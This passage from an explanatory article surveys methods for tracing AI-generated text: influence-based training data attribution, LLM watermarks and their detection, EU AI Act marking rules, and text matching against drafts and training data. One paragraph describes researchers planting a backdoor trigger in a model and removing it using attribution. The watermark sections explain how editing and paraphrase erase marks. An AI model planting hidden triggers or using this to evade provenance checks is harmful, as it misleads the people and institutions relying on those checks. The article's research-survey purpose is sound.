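- GradSim ignores curvature and measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. In the example above, it would rank the essay first.
- TrackStar estimates curvature from how the gradients of training examples and queries vary, and reduces the effect of directions that dominate the queries.
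- K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion numbers with two million. It assumes that the inputs and the gradients are statistically independent.

In this comparison, all three methods also compressed the gradients and scaled them to the same length.

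*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the inverse Hessian as intractable at the scale of its model. Instead of estimating influence, it retrieves training passages whose representations resemble the output's.

Neural networks violate the formula's assumptions, so a better approximation would not solve every problem. The formula requires a true minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Developers usually stop training before reaching one, and the loss may be flat or curve downward in some directions. The standard fixes make H invertible, but the result no longer estimates the effect of retraining without the example.

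Retraining is also an unstable standard, because two runs on the same data can produce different models if they start from different random weights. Scores for single examples can miss the combined effect of a group. If a thousand websites contain the Gettysburg Address, removing one of them changes almost nothing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

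### Models retrained without a pattern or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the examples that influence functions rank highest are related to the output. They chose four grammar patterns and a large set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each pattern, they trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that contained the pattern. For facts, they removed sentences that named both entities in the fact, along with some that named only one. They used GPT-2-type models, which are an older and small design, and training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

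They then kept the test items that the full model got right and the other model got wrong, because the full model had evidently learned those items from the removed sentences. For each item, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern or fact.

The table shows the best result among the three influence methods for the largest models, alongside the result for BM25, a keyword search. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words, and doesn't use the model.

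| Pattern or fact | Example | Share of top ten | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars. | Up to 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore. | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts in Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text | Warsaw, capital of Poland | Up to 35% | Worse |
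| Facts in Wikipedia | Warsaw, capital of Poland | Up to 26% | Worse |

In most comparisons, sentences with the relevant property scored higher on average than other sentences, so the scores carry information. K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest.

These figures come from a favorable setup. The researchers ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of a test item than an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". Someone investigating an ordinary output has no incorrect version to compare it with. Without that comparison, the rankings were much less useful for reflexives and for words that need a negative, but the keyword search did substantially better on facts.

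A sentence that lacked the pattern could still be relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", the ranking might include a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to a male subject. The results for facts are harder to interpret. In the Wikipedia model's top ten under K-FAC, 66 percent of the sentences named only one of the two entities and 19 percent named both. A sentence about Paris that never mentions France doesn't support the claim that Paris is France's capital, but it could have contributed to the answer by making "Paris" a more familiar name. The experiment can't show whether it did.

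Some results look like side effects of the method. About 22 percent of the top sentences for facts had no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling the gradients to the same length, which gives names more weight in short texts.

The evidence on facts also rests on a small share of the test items. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, and the full model had learned only 52 facts in Common Corpus and 261 in Wikipedia that the model trained without those sentences had not. The researchers used a single random seed, so they could not measure how much the rankings vary between training runs. Attribution results are not obviously better for larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting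 a fact among the 500 top-ranked documents in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified training data could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame.

### Which change a score describes

Two influence methods can disagree even if both are accurate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that an influence score depends on three choices: which behavior of the model to explain, how to change the training example, and how the model responds to the change. For instance, a method could estimate the effect of removing the example or of giving it less weight, and it could assume that the model is retrained from scratch or takes one small training step from its current weights.

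They tested this on an image classifier simple enough to compute the effects accurately. Changing any of the three choices could substantially change the ranking. The ranking based on a single training step was almost unrelated to the ranking based on letting the model settle at a new minimum. Some of the disagreement between methods therefore comes from measuring different things, and better approximations won't remove it.

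The choice of behavior also mattered when Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions. They gave some training examples wrong answers and gave others explanations that didn't match the question. Each attribution method then ranked the training examples, with a score of 1 if all the corrupted examples came first. Methods that measured influence on the answer token scored 0.64 to 0.94 at finding the wrong answers, while those that measured influence on the explanation scored 0.11 to 0.13. The order reversed for mismatched explanations, where GradSim scored 0.60 when it used the explanation and 0.24 when it used the model's preference for one answer over another.

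For "Plot 14", a ranking for the word "leek" could therefore list different documents than a ranking for the whole poem, and neither would be wrong.

Influence scores can find real causes when they are set up suitably. Li and colleagues trained a model to give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts, and the trigger worked 80.9 percent of the time. They then used TracIn, which adds up gradient scores from several points in training, to rank the training examples by their influence on the answer token. After they removed the top 10 percent of examples and retrained, the trigger worked only about 5 percent of the time.

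### Disagreement between families of methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods from four families. The families use gradients, the model's internal states, shared words, and separate models that represent a text's meaning as a vector. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each and compared how the methods ranked 1,000 training documents for each combination of model and dataset.

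Methods from different families agreed little. Rankings based on gradients had a negligible correlation with rankings based on meaning vectors. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents a second method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65 percent only between methods based on shared words and methods based on meaning vectors.

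Low agreement doesn't show which method is right, and Schoenegger and Roth did not try to determine that. They suggest that the families of methods capture different kinds of influence, and that a full account may need several of them. They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim about influence, even after other methods gave negative results. In a lawsuit, each side could do this with the same output.

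### Repeated facts and diluted evidence

A fact or a famous text usually appears in many training documents, which makes its source harder to find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the model could have learned the answers only from the fine-tuning documents. For a fact stated in N documents, they counted how many of those documents appeared in the top N of the attribution ranking.

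A gradient method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents when each invented fact appeared in one document, but less than 10 percent when each appeared in 50. EK-FAC, a refined version of K-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent with the same change. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's result to nearly zero. Keyword search still worked well, mainly because the invented facts used distinctive names.

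Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two design choices. One is the use of ordinary loss, whose gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident:

gradient of loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

Here p is the probability the model gives to the token. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore counts for only a hundredth as much as it would with log-odds. If a model has learned a fact thoroughly, the tokens that state it may barely count. The other choice is averaging over a whole document, which dilutes the effect of a few informative tokens with many irrelevant ones.

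Together, replacing the loss with negative log-odds and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one test with 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient method went from finding 1 percent of them to all of them.

Changing the loss also helped in a retraining test on an existing dataset. When Yu and colleagues removed the documents TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy on the related facts fell by 8 percent with the old scores and 40 percent with the new ones, evidently because the documents ranked highest by the new scores mattered more. Averaging only the top tokens made much less difference in this test, and outside a controlled test there are no known correct answers to use in choosing how many tokens to keep. All these tests used one-token answers, and Yu and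 colleagues recommend caution in applying existing methods to copyright or to assigning credit.

### Following the whole training run

Other researchers have improved estimates of what retraining would do. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that training data attribution should be judged by how well it supports decisions about pretraining, and that its distinctive value is explanation. This value doesn't depend on dividing credit with a user.

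*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does not assume that training reached a minimum. It works backward through every step of the actual training run to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each example's importance would have affected the output. It keeps the starting weights and data order fixed, so the result describes one particular model, not what the same data would produce on average.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random samples of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the predicted and actual losses using the LDS, which researchers also use for deletions from a prompt. With 1 percent of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, where the best earlier methods scored about 0.25. It scored 0.97 on fine-tuning Gemma-2B, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data.

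This accuracy requires three to five times as much computation for each output as training the model. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation for large sets of outputs by analyzing weighted combinations of them together, and have tested this on a language model with 92 million parameters. The training process must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data have predictable effects. One way to achieve this is to start the analysis after the first few hundred training steps, but the scores then leave out the data from those steps. In the Gemma test, the scores covered only the fine-tuning data, not the much larger collection the model had learned from earlier.

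Training from scratch has proved harder. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text and arithmetic problems and applied MAGIC to a run of 30,518 steps. The calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to represent, which left 44.7 percent of the scores unusable. Limiting the size of the numbers fixed this, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, close to chance. For stretches of 100 steps, it was 0.86 to 0.99.

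Even the accurate rankings applied only to the training run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed or other training settings, the correlation between the old and new rankings of the same passages was at most 0.09. Patterns for whole categories of data were more consistent. Worked arithmetic examples had strong effects across runs. A model trained without them solved none of 200 test problems, while one trained without a random selection of data solved 148. The evidence therefore better supports a claim that a model learned a skill from worked examples than a claim that it learned the skill from a particular page.

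### Working backward from the output

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces DABGO, which reverses the usual approach by training on the output and measuring the effect on the training data. It makes two copies of the model and trains each for ten small steps, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then ranks every training passage by how much its loss differs between the two copies, with the largest difference first. This assumes that if learning the output changes how well the model predicts a passage, the passage probably helped produce the output.

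Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on small GPT-2-type models trained on Wikipedia abstracts and on literature. In their main test, they trained the model for one extra step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the output's probability changed. On Wikipedia, keyword search did better with only the top passage, and DABGO did better with three or more. They also retrained the literature model without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for each of four outputs. Removing the passages DABGO chose increased the loss more than removing those chosen by TrackStar, keyword search or a method based on meaning vectors. The retraining result is direct evidence of influence, but the test was narrow because it covered only four outputs from a small model.

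For the Wikipedia outputs, Berdoz and colleagues prompted the model with only a subject's name, such as "Paris", to minimize the prompt's effect. That makes it easier to study what the training data contributed, but it leaves untested how DABGO would rank passages when the prompt contains a whole story or draft.

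## Watermarks in mixed human and model text

The methods described so far are attempts to infer, after the fact, how an output was produced. A company that runs a model can instead add a watermark, a hidden signal in the choice of tokens, as the model generates text. Someone with the secret key can then check a finished text for the watermark without having the prompt or the model.

### How the Gumbel-max watermark works

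When software draws a token from the next-token distribution, it normally uses random numbers that nobody records. A watermark replaces them with numbers that look random but that anyone with the key can reproduce. Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, analyze one of the best-known schemes, the Gumbel-max watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed. It chooses each token as follows:

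1. A hash function, which scrambles its input into random-looking numbers, takes the key and the last few tokens. It gives every token in the vocabulary a number U between 0 and 1.
2. The model computes its next-token distribution as usual, which gives every token a probability P.
3. The software picks the token with the largest value of log(U)/P.

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the largest value is the one closest to zero. A high U or a high P makes a token more likely to be chosen. As an example with invented figures, suppose the model is again writing from the woman's summary and has reached "one green blade in the".

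| Next token | P | U | log(U)/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gravel" | 0.55 | 0.40 | −1.67 |
| "asphalt" | 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.96 |
| "dirt" | 0.15 | 0.20 | −10.73 |

Here the scheme picks "asphalt", although "gravel" was more likely. A different key or different preceding words would change the values of U, and over many such draws the scheme would pick "gravel" 55 percent of the time. It therefore preserves the model's probabilities. This works because −log(U)/P behaves like a random waiting time that tends to be shorter for likelier tokens, and each token's chance of having the shortest wait is exactly P.

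To check a text, the holder of the key recomputes U for each token from the words before it. If a person wrote the token, its U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, averaging 1/2. If the watermarked model chose the token, its U tends to be higher, because the watermark makes the model more likely to choose tokens with a high U.

### Why predictable words carry almost no mark

How much higher depends on P. When the chosen token had probability P, the chance that its U is at most r is r^(1/P), which gives

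average U = 1 / (1 + P)

The last column of the table shows how many such tokens a text needs for its expected average U to exceed 1/2 by three standard errors. Chance alone produces a margin that large in about one in 740 texts.

| Probability of the chosen token | Average U | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.909 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 27 |
| 0.90 | 0.526 | about 1,100 |
| 0.99 | 0.5025 | about 119,000 |

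A token with a probability of 0.99 would have been chosen with almost any U, so its selection is almost no evidence of a watermark. Some detectors are more efficient than a plain average, but none can recover evidence that the token choices don't contain.

### Copied, recited and reworded text

When a model polishes the woman's full draft, it copies most of her words. Each copied word is nearly certain given the draft in the model's context, so it carries almost no watermark. The watermark is concentrated where the model changed something, so in a polished draft it comes fairly close to separating her wording from the model's.

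Memorized text is an exception to this pattern. When a model reproduces a text such as *Alice in Wonderland*, it can assign each next token a probability of about 99 percent, and at that probability the average U is 0.5025. If a user asks for the Gettysburg Address, the model's recitation will be nearly unmarked, although the user typed none of it. An unmarked passage may therefore have come from the user or from a famous text the model memorized.

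The opposite error occurs when the model writes from the woman's summary, because a watermark is evidence of who chose the words, not of who supplied the story. The model chooses nearly all the words, so marks run through the whole poem, including the lines that retell what happened to her father's plot. Even "gravel", a word she supplied, would have an average U of 0.645 at a probability of 0.55.

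A watermark's signal is strongest at tokens that had high surprisal given the prompt. Xie and colleagues subtract this same surprisal when they compute the user's contribution, so the two methods can be wrong in the same way. When a model recites a speech, the tokens have little surprisal and carry few marks, so both methods would understate the model's contribution. Agreement between them would therefore not be independent confirmation.

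However, a watermark can reveal what a conversation log cannot in the case Amin and colleagues raised, where a user pastes in an argument that another model wrote. If the other model used a watermark, the pasted argument already carries its marks, which survive copying because U depends only on the key and the neighboring words. Finding them requires the other model's key.

### Watermarks in use

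Google watermarks text from its Gemini models with a system called SynthID. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of the same method, which the company is applying to its Claude models. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI has implemented the Gumbel-max watermark internally.

SynthID picks tokens by a somewhat different rule, so the formula for average U doesn't apply exactly, but the same principle holds. The key determines only the choices that a random number would otherwise have determined, so it can't mark text where only one word fits. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica".

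According to Anthropic, if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the marks can sit only in the corrections, which may be too few to detect. Code carries fewer marks than most other text because so much of it has to be exact. Anthropic also says that a detected watermark cannot show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and has no bearing on ownership or authorship. Anthropic's support article *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that marked output may contain ideas, text or data from another source.

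These statements describe the design. They don't show how many corrections make a mark detectable, because Anthropic gives no detection rates for proofreading, translation or copying.

Anthropic says that translations carry a watermark because Claude chooses every word. But it also says that a word with no good alternative carries no mark, so a translated poem should be marked more heavily than a translated list of machine parts. Watermarks and the surprisal ratio can also give very different results for the same translation. In the earlier example of a private note, the ratio attributed 97 percent of the translation to the user, although the model had chosen the words.

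Claude's watermark now covers current models and many older ones. On several of the older models, it may be unreliable if a developer changes the token sampling settings. Anthropic offers its detector only to eligible organizations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational institutions, and to some businesses, so most writers cannot check their own text. Keeping the watermark's key private limits forgery, because anyone who had the key could put a convincing mark on text the model never wrote.

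### What later edits erase

Each U depends on the preceding tokens as well as the key, so changing one word can erase several marks. In the experiments by Blanchet and colleagues, the hash function used the previous three tokens. Suppose the model wrote "one green blade in the gravel", with one token per word, and the woman changes "blade" to "shoot". The new word has no mark, and "in", "the" and "gravel" lose theirs too, even though the model chose them.

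Scattered edits remove marks quickly, because a token keeps its mark only if it and the three tokens before it are all unchanged. If a user replaces 10 percent of the tokens at random, about 66 percent of the marks survive (0.9⁴). If the user replaces 40 percent, only 13 percent survive. Someone who treated every unmarked token as the user's would greatly overestimate how much the user had rewritten.

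If a user restates a model's argument entirely in her own words, the watermark disappears even though the model devised the argument.

### Finding whole passages

Mixed text is easiest to analyze when someone has pasted an intact passage from a model into a longer document. A single score for the whole document can still miss the passage, because the unmarked text around it dilutes the average.

Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts*, therefore tested stretches of many lengths. To locate a passage's edges, they developed the Adaptive Online Locator (AOL). For the Gumbel-max watermark, AOL gives each token a score of log(1/(1 − U)), which averages 1 in unmarked text and more in marked text. Single scores are very noisy, so AOL averages each with its neighbors, adjusting how many neighbors it includes as it goes. It then flags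 tokens whose averaged score is above a threshold, such as 1.3.

Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap between the flagged tokens and the true passage. They divided the number of tokens in both by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1. If a method flags 300 tokens and 240 of them belong to a 300-token passage, the score is 240/360, or 0.67. In texts where a tenth of the words came from a watermarked model, AOL averaged between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the watermark, the model and the type of document. In one comparison, a search of every possible stretch reached 0.98 but took about an hour per text, while AOL took two seconds.

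The researchers then had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the watermarked passages, and AOL's overlap scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.22. The method is useful for finding a pasted paragraph that nobody has reworked.

### Estimating the marked share

An editor may care more about how much of a text is watermarked than about where the marks are. Li and colleagues showed that, for one popular family of watermarks, the editor cannot determine this proportion from the marks alone.

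Some watermarks use a key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step, and make the model somewhat more likely to choose green tokens. A detector then counts the green tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green, so that about half of the tokens a human writes are green by chance, and 60 percent of a text's tokens are green. The model may have written the whole text and chosen green 60 percent of the time, written 40 percent of it and chosen green 75 percent of the time, or written 20 percent and chosen only green. The count is the same in all three cases, and a longer text would not help to distinguish them.

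The Gumbel-max watermark provides more information, because U can take any value between 0 and 1. Marked tokens rarely have a very low U, so a shortage of low values reveals how much of the text is marked. The simplest estimator that Li and colleagues consider is

marked share ≈ 1 − (share of tokens with U ≤ δ) / δ

where δ is a small cutoff. With δ = 0.1, an unmarked text of 1,000 tokens should have about 100 tokens at or below the cutoff. If it has 70, the estimate is 30 percent. But chance alone moves that count by about 8 in either direction, so a text of this length might as easily have given 22 or 38 percent.

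A refined estimator uses all the values of U and corrects for marked tokens with low values. It estimates how common those tokens are from marked text generated by a similar open model. Li and colleagues tested it on OPT-1.3B, a small older model from Meta, at two temperatures, a setting that controls how readily a model picks unlikely tokens. The average error was 0.4 percentage points at a temperature of 1 and 3.9 at 0.7, where the model's choices were more predictable. On Llama 3.1 8B at 0.7, it was 7.5. The tests used 500 continuations of 500 tokens each. Error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tokens, so a single essay would give a much rougher figure.

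The meaning of the estimate depends on how the text was produced. The next table applies the simple estimator to three unedited outputs from a watermarked model, each 1,000 tokens long. In this example, copied and memorized tokens have a probability of 0.99, and all others have a probability of 0.5.

| Text | Expected tokens with U ≤ 0.1 | Estimated marked share |
|---|---|---|
| Polished draft with 800 copied tokens and 200 new ones | 80 | 20% |
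| Recited speech | 98 | 2% |
| Poem written from a summary | 10 | 90% |

For the polished draft, the estimate matches the share of words the model introduced. For the speech, it badly mismeasures the model's contribution. For the poem, it is about right on wording but doesn't count the woman's story as her contribution.

Li and colleagues suggest that institutions could limit AI-generated content, such as to 10 percent for legal briefs and academic papers and perhaps 50 percent for homework. The recited speech would pass either limit. They also acknowledge that the share of tokens does not measure importance, since the marked 10 percent of a document could contain its main point.

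### Detection, discovery and classification

Blanchet and colleagues asked how precisely anyone could locate marks that survive in scattered places after editing. They distinguish three goals:

- Detection means deciding whether a text contains any surviving marks at all.
- Discovery means flagging at least one token, while the expected share of flags that are wrong approaches zero as texts get longer.
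- Classification means sorting the whole text, so that the share of wrong flags and the share of missed marks both approach zero.

Whether a goal is achievable depends on three features of a text with n tokens. The share of tokens still marked is about n^(−p), so a larger p means fewer marks. At each position, the model gives its most likely token a probability of about 1 − n^(−q), so a larger q means more predictable text. About n^α rare tokens could appear instead. The results below exclude texts that fall exactly on a boundary.

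| Goal | Possible when |
|---|---|
| Detection | p + q < 1 and 2p + q < 1 + α |
| Discovery | p + q < 1 and p < α |
| Classification | Never, for rules that judge each token by its own U |

A hypothetical text of 1,000 tokens, 100 of them still marked, shows where the condition p < α comes from. At every position, the model assigned a probability of 0.9 to the most likely token and divided the other 0.1 equally among rare tokens. About 10 of the marked tokens will then be rare, and these are the ones with a U very close to 1.

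With 100 rare tokens to choose from, each has a probability of 0.001. About six of the marked tokens will have a U above 0.999, and only about one of the 900 unmarked tokens will exceed 0.999 by chance, so most tokens flagged at that cutoff will be marked. With only 10 rare tokens, each has a probability of 0.01, and the natural cutoff drops to 0.99. About seven marked tokens exceed it, but so do nine unmarked ones.

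In the theorem's notation, p and q are both 1/3, and α is 2/3 in the first case and 1/3 in the second. These exponents describe how the underlying quantities change as texts grow, so a single text can only illustrate them. Discovery is possible only in the first case, but detection is possible in both because it can add up weak evidence from the whole text. A detector can therefore be right that a document contains watermarked text even when no rule of this kind could reliably identify a single watermarked word.

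The example also shows why classification fails. Even in the favorable case, the cutoff of 0.999 catches about six of the 100 marked tokens. The model strongly favored about 90 of the others, and their average U is 0.526, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. A cutoff low enough to catch most of them would also flag most of the 900 unmarked tokens. Blanchet and colleagues proved that this conflict arises for every combination of p, q and α in their model.

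The proof applies only to rules that use each token's U separately. Model-written and human-written passages often span many tokens, so a rule that also uses neighboring tokens, as AOL does, may do better. Blanchet and colleagues leave that question open. Their strict standard for classification requires both kinds of error to vanish, and a method could be useful without meeting it.

### How well the best method does

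Blanchet and colleagues also developed SPOT, a method that chooses its cutoff from the text itself. For each possible cutoff, it compares the number of tokens above it with the number expected by chance. If seven tokens lie above 0.999 and about one is expected by chance, roughly a seventh of the flags would be wrong. SPOT uses the lowest cutoff at which the estimated share of wrong flags is acceptable.

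For the main test, OPT-1.3B wrote 400-token continuations of 1,000 news documents. In one set of trials, the researchers replaced between 10 and 40 percent of the tokens at random, then used SPOT, AOL and WISER, another segment finder, to find the surviving marks. They allowed each method to flag at most 5 percent of the unmarked tokens. The table shows the share of surviving marks each method found.

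| Temperature | SPOT | WISER | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 9% | 4% |

Flagging 5 percent of all tokens at random would find 5 percent of the marks. AOL had done well on intact passages but did no better than chance here, so scattered edits are a different and harder problem. SPOT was clearly the best of the three methods, but at low temperature it was also not far above chance. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned each method's settings on texts where they knew the right answers.

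Even with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, many of the tokens a method flags can be wrong if few tokens in the text are marked. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, 100 of them still marked, and a method finds 60 percent of the marked tokens with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It correctly flags 60 tokens and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 unmarked ones, so 43 percent of its 105 flags are wrong. It also misses 40 marked tokens.

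At the detection rates SPOT achieved, the results for the same text would be worse, with 43 correct flags and 45 wrong ones at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, 12 flags would be correct and 45 wrong, so almost four in five would be mistakes. The share of mistakes falls if more of the text is marked. With 500 marked tokens, the method that finds 60 percent of them would make 300 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, so 8 percent would be mistakes. A highlighted word is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how much of the whole text is marked. The same problem arises when courts ask for error rates.

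### What European law requires for assisted editing

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers a recognized way to comply, and the Commission reports that about 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July.

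The law firm Freshfields says that the code requires watermarks in free-form text only when it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. A short poem could therefore lack a watermark even if a model wrote all of it. Besides watermarks, the code covers digitally signed metadata attached to files. Logging by the company is optional.

The duty to mark doesn't depend on how much the user contributed. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) explain that content need not be solely AI-generated to fall under Article 50, and that material mixed with human work also counts as synthetic. But they recognize several exceptions and limits that affect editing:

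- The duty does not apply to a system that performs an assistive function for standard editing.
- Nor does it apply when a system does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.
- Output that merely reproduces existing content falls outside the rule altogether.

Translation shows how hard it is to decide which text needs marking. According to the law firm Covington, the draft guidelines exempted grammar and spelling correction but required marking for translations and summaries, which they treated as substantive changes. According to another firm, Stephenson Harwood, the final version exempts AI-generated translations, source code, and standard editing that leaves substance and meaning unchanged. Anthropic watermarks translations despite the exemption.

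The law therefore requires no mark if a model corrects the spelling in "Plot 14", but it does require one if the model writes a long poem from her summary, even though the story is hers. The cases in between are less clear, because the legal test concerns changes in meaning, while a watermark's strength depends on how freely the model can choose words. A model could rephrase every line without changing its meaning, which would leave a strong watermark in text that may be exempt. It could also reverse the meaning of a paragraph by inserting a single "not", and no detector would find that substantial change.

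Organizations that publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest have a separate duty to disclose that AI was involved, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no such duty, although the company that provides the system must still mark its output.

The law firm PLMJ reports that the code classes watermark detection in free-form text among the less reliable methods and restricts access to specialists.

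## Text matching and records of what was supplied

Anyone who has the user's text and the output can compare them without access to the model or a watermark key. A log of everything the model received makes this comparison more reliable and also records inputs that left no trace in the output's wording.

### Aligning a draft with its polished version

A common alignment algorithm finds the longest run of words that two texts share, then repeats the search on each side of that run until nothing more matches. Suppose the woman's draft of "Plot 14" contains the line "When I went back I found one leek coming up through the gravel", and the model polishes it to "I went back and found a single leek pushing up through the gravel".

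The longest shared run is "up through the gravel". The algorithm then finds "I went back" to its left, followed by "found" and "leek". These matches cover 9 of the 13 words in the polished line, leaving "and", "a", "single" and "pushing" to the model. The usual similarity score is twice the number of matched words divided by the total number of words in both lines, which here is 18/26 = 0.69. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) used an algorithm of this kind to measure how much writers had changed AI drafts, and notes that the algorithm's scores tend to be too high.

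If the model received an unpublished draft and repeats a long passage from it word for word, it almost certainly copied the passage. Alignment does much worse with paraphrase. If the model had written "A lone green stalk had pierced the crushed stone", the only word matching the user's sentence would be "the", although the image is hers.

Alignment also doesn't show whether the model would have used a phrase anyway. If the polished poem keeps "for thirty years", the algorithm credits the user, but a model given only the title might have written the same words. Short matches are very common. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that almost all the texts they checked, by people or models, contained a 30-character string that also appeared online.

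### Matching meaning instead of words

Software can catch paraphrases by comparing vectors that represent each passage's meaning. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, using scientific articles into which language models had inserted paraphrased paragraphs from other articles. Word-sequence matching found only 5 to 8 percent of the copied text. The best vector method found 82 to 83 percent, but only 45 to 58 percent of what it flagged was copied. On a plagiarism collection from 2012, word matching missed most of the copying, but 93 to 99 percent of what it flagged was correct.

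*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rarely change numbers when they paraphrase, so "thirty" might remain after most of the woman's other words have been replaced. In that year's task, teams searched 100,000 articles for the two to four sources behind each machine-written paper. The best system combined word matching with vectors, searched for one sentence at a time, and placed 85 percent of the sources among its top ten results.

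Similar meaning is weaker evidence of copying than identical wording, because two people can independently write about a father's garden. Having the draft is still a great advantage, because software can then count exactly how many words changed. Bao and colleagues' detector uses only the finished text, and its estimates of AI editing have a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the actual amount of change.

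### Searching the training data for matches

Exact matching can also look for text that the model may have learned in training. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data is public. For one of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works as follows:

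1. An index, built in advance, sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The tool can then look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.
2. Starting from each token in the response, the tool finds the longest run of tokens that appears verbatim in the training data. It discards runs that sit inside longer ones, continue past the end of a sentence, or begin or end partway through a word.
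3. It multiplies together how frequent each token in a run is and keeps the runs with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. A response of 400 tokens keeps 20 runs.
4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by keyword similarity to the prompt and response combined.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. The ranking uses the prompt, so the user's wording can affect which training documents appear first.

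Liu and colleagues say that users should not interpret the documents OLMoTrace matches as causes of the output or as citations for it. Unlike an influence score, a match does not estimate what the model would have written without that document in its training data. If a user pastes in a published article and the model copies a sentence from it, OLMoTrace could highlight that sentence as a training match even though it came from the prompt. Aerni and colleagues deal with this by subtracting from each match the longest string it shares with the prompt. This would also wrongly discount a speech that the model had memorized if the user happened to quote it.

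A retraining experiment shows more directly why a match does not establish a cause. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of the sequences.

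In some cases, near-copies or shorter fragments remained in the data. In others, the sequence was predictable, such as a list of consecutive numbers. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches cut the figure to about 1 percent. The researchers also fine-tuned a model to reproduce chosen texts from data that had no long overlap with them, so failing to find a text in the training data does not rule out training as its source.

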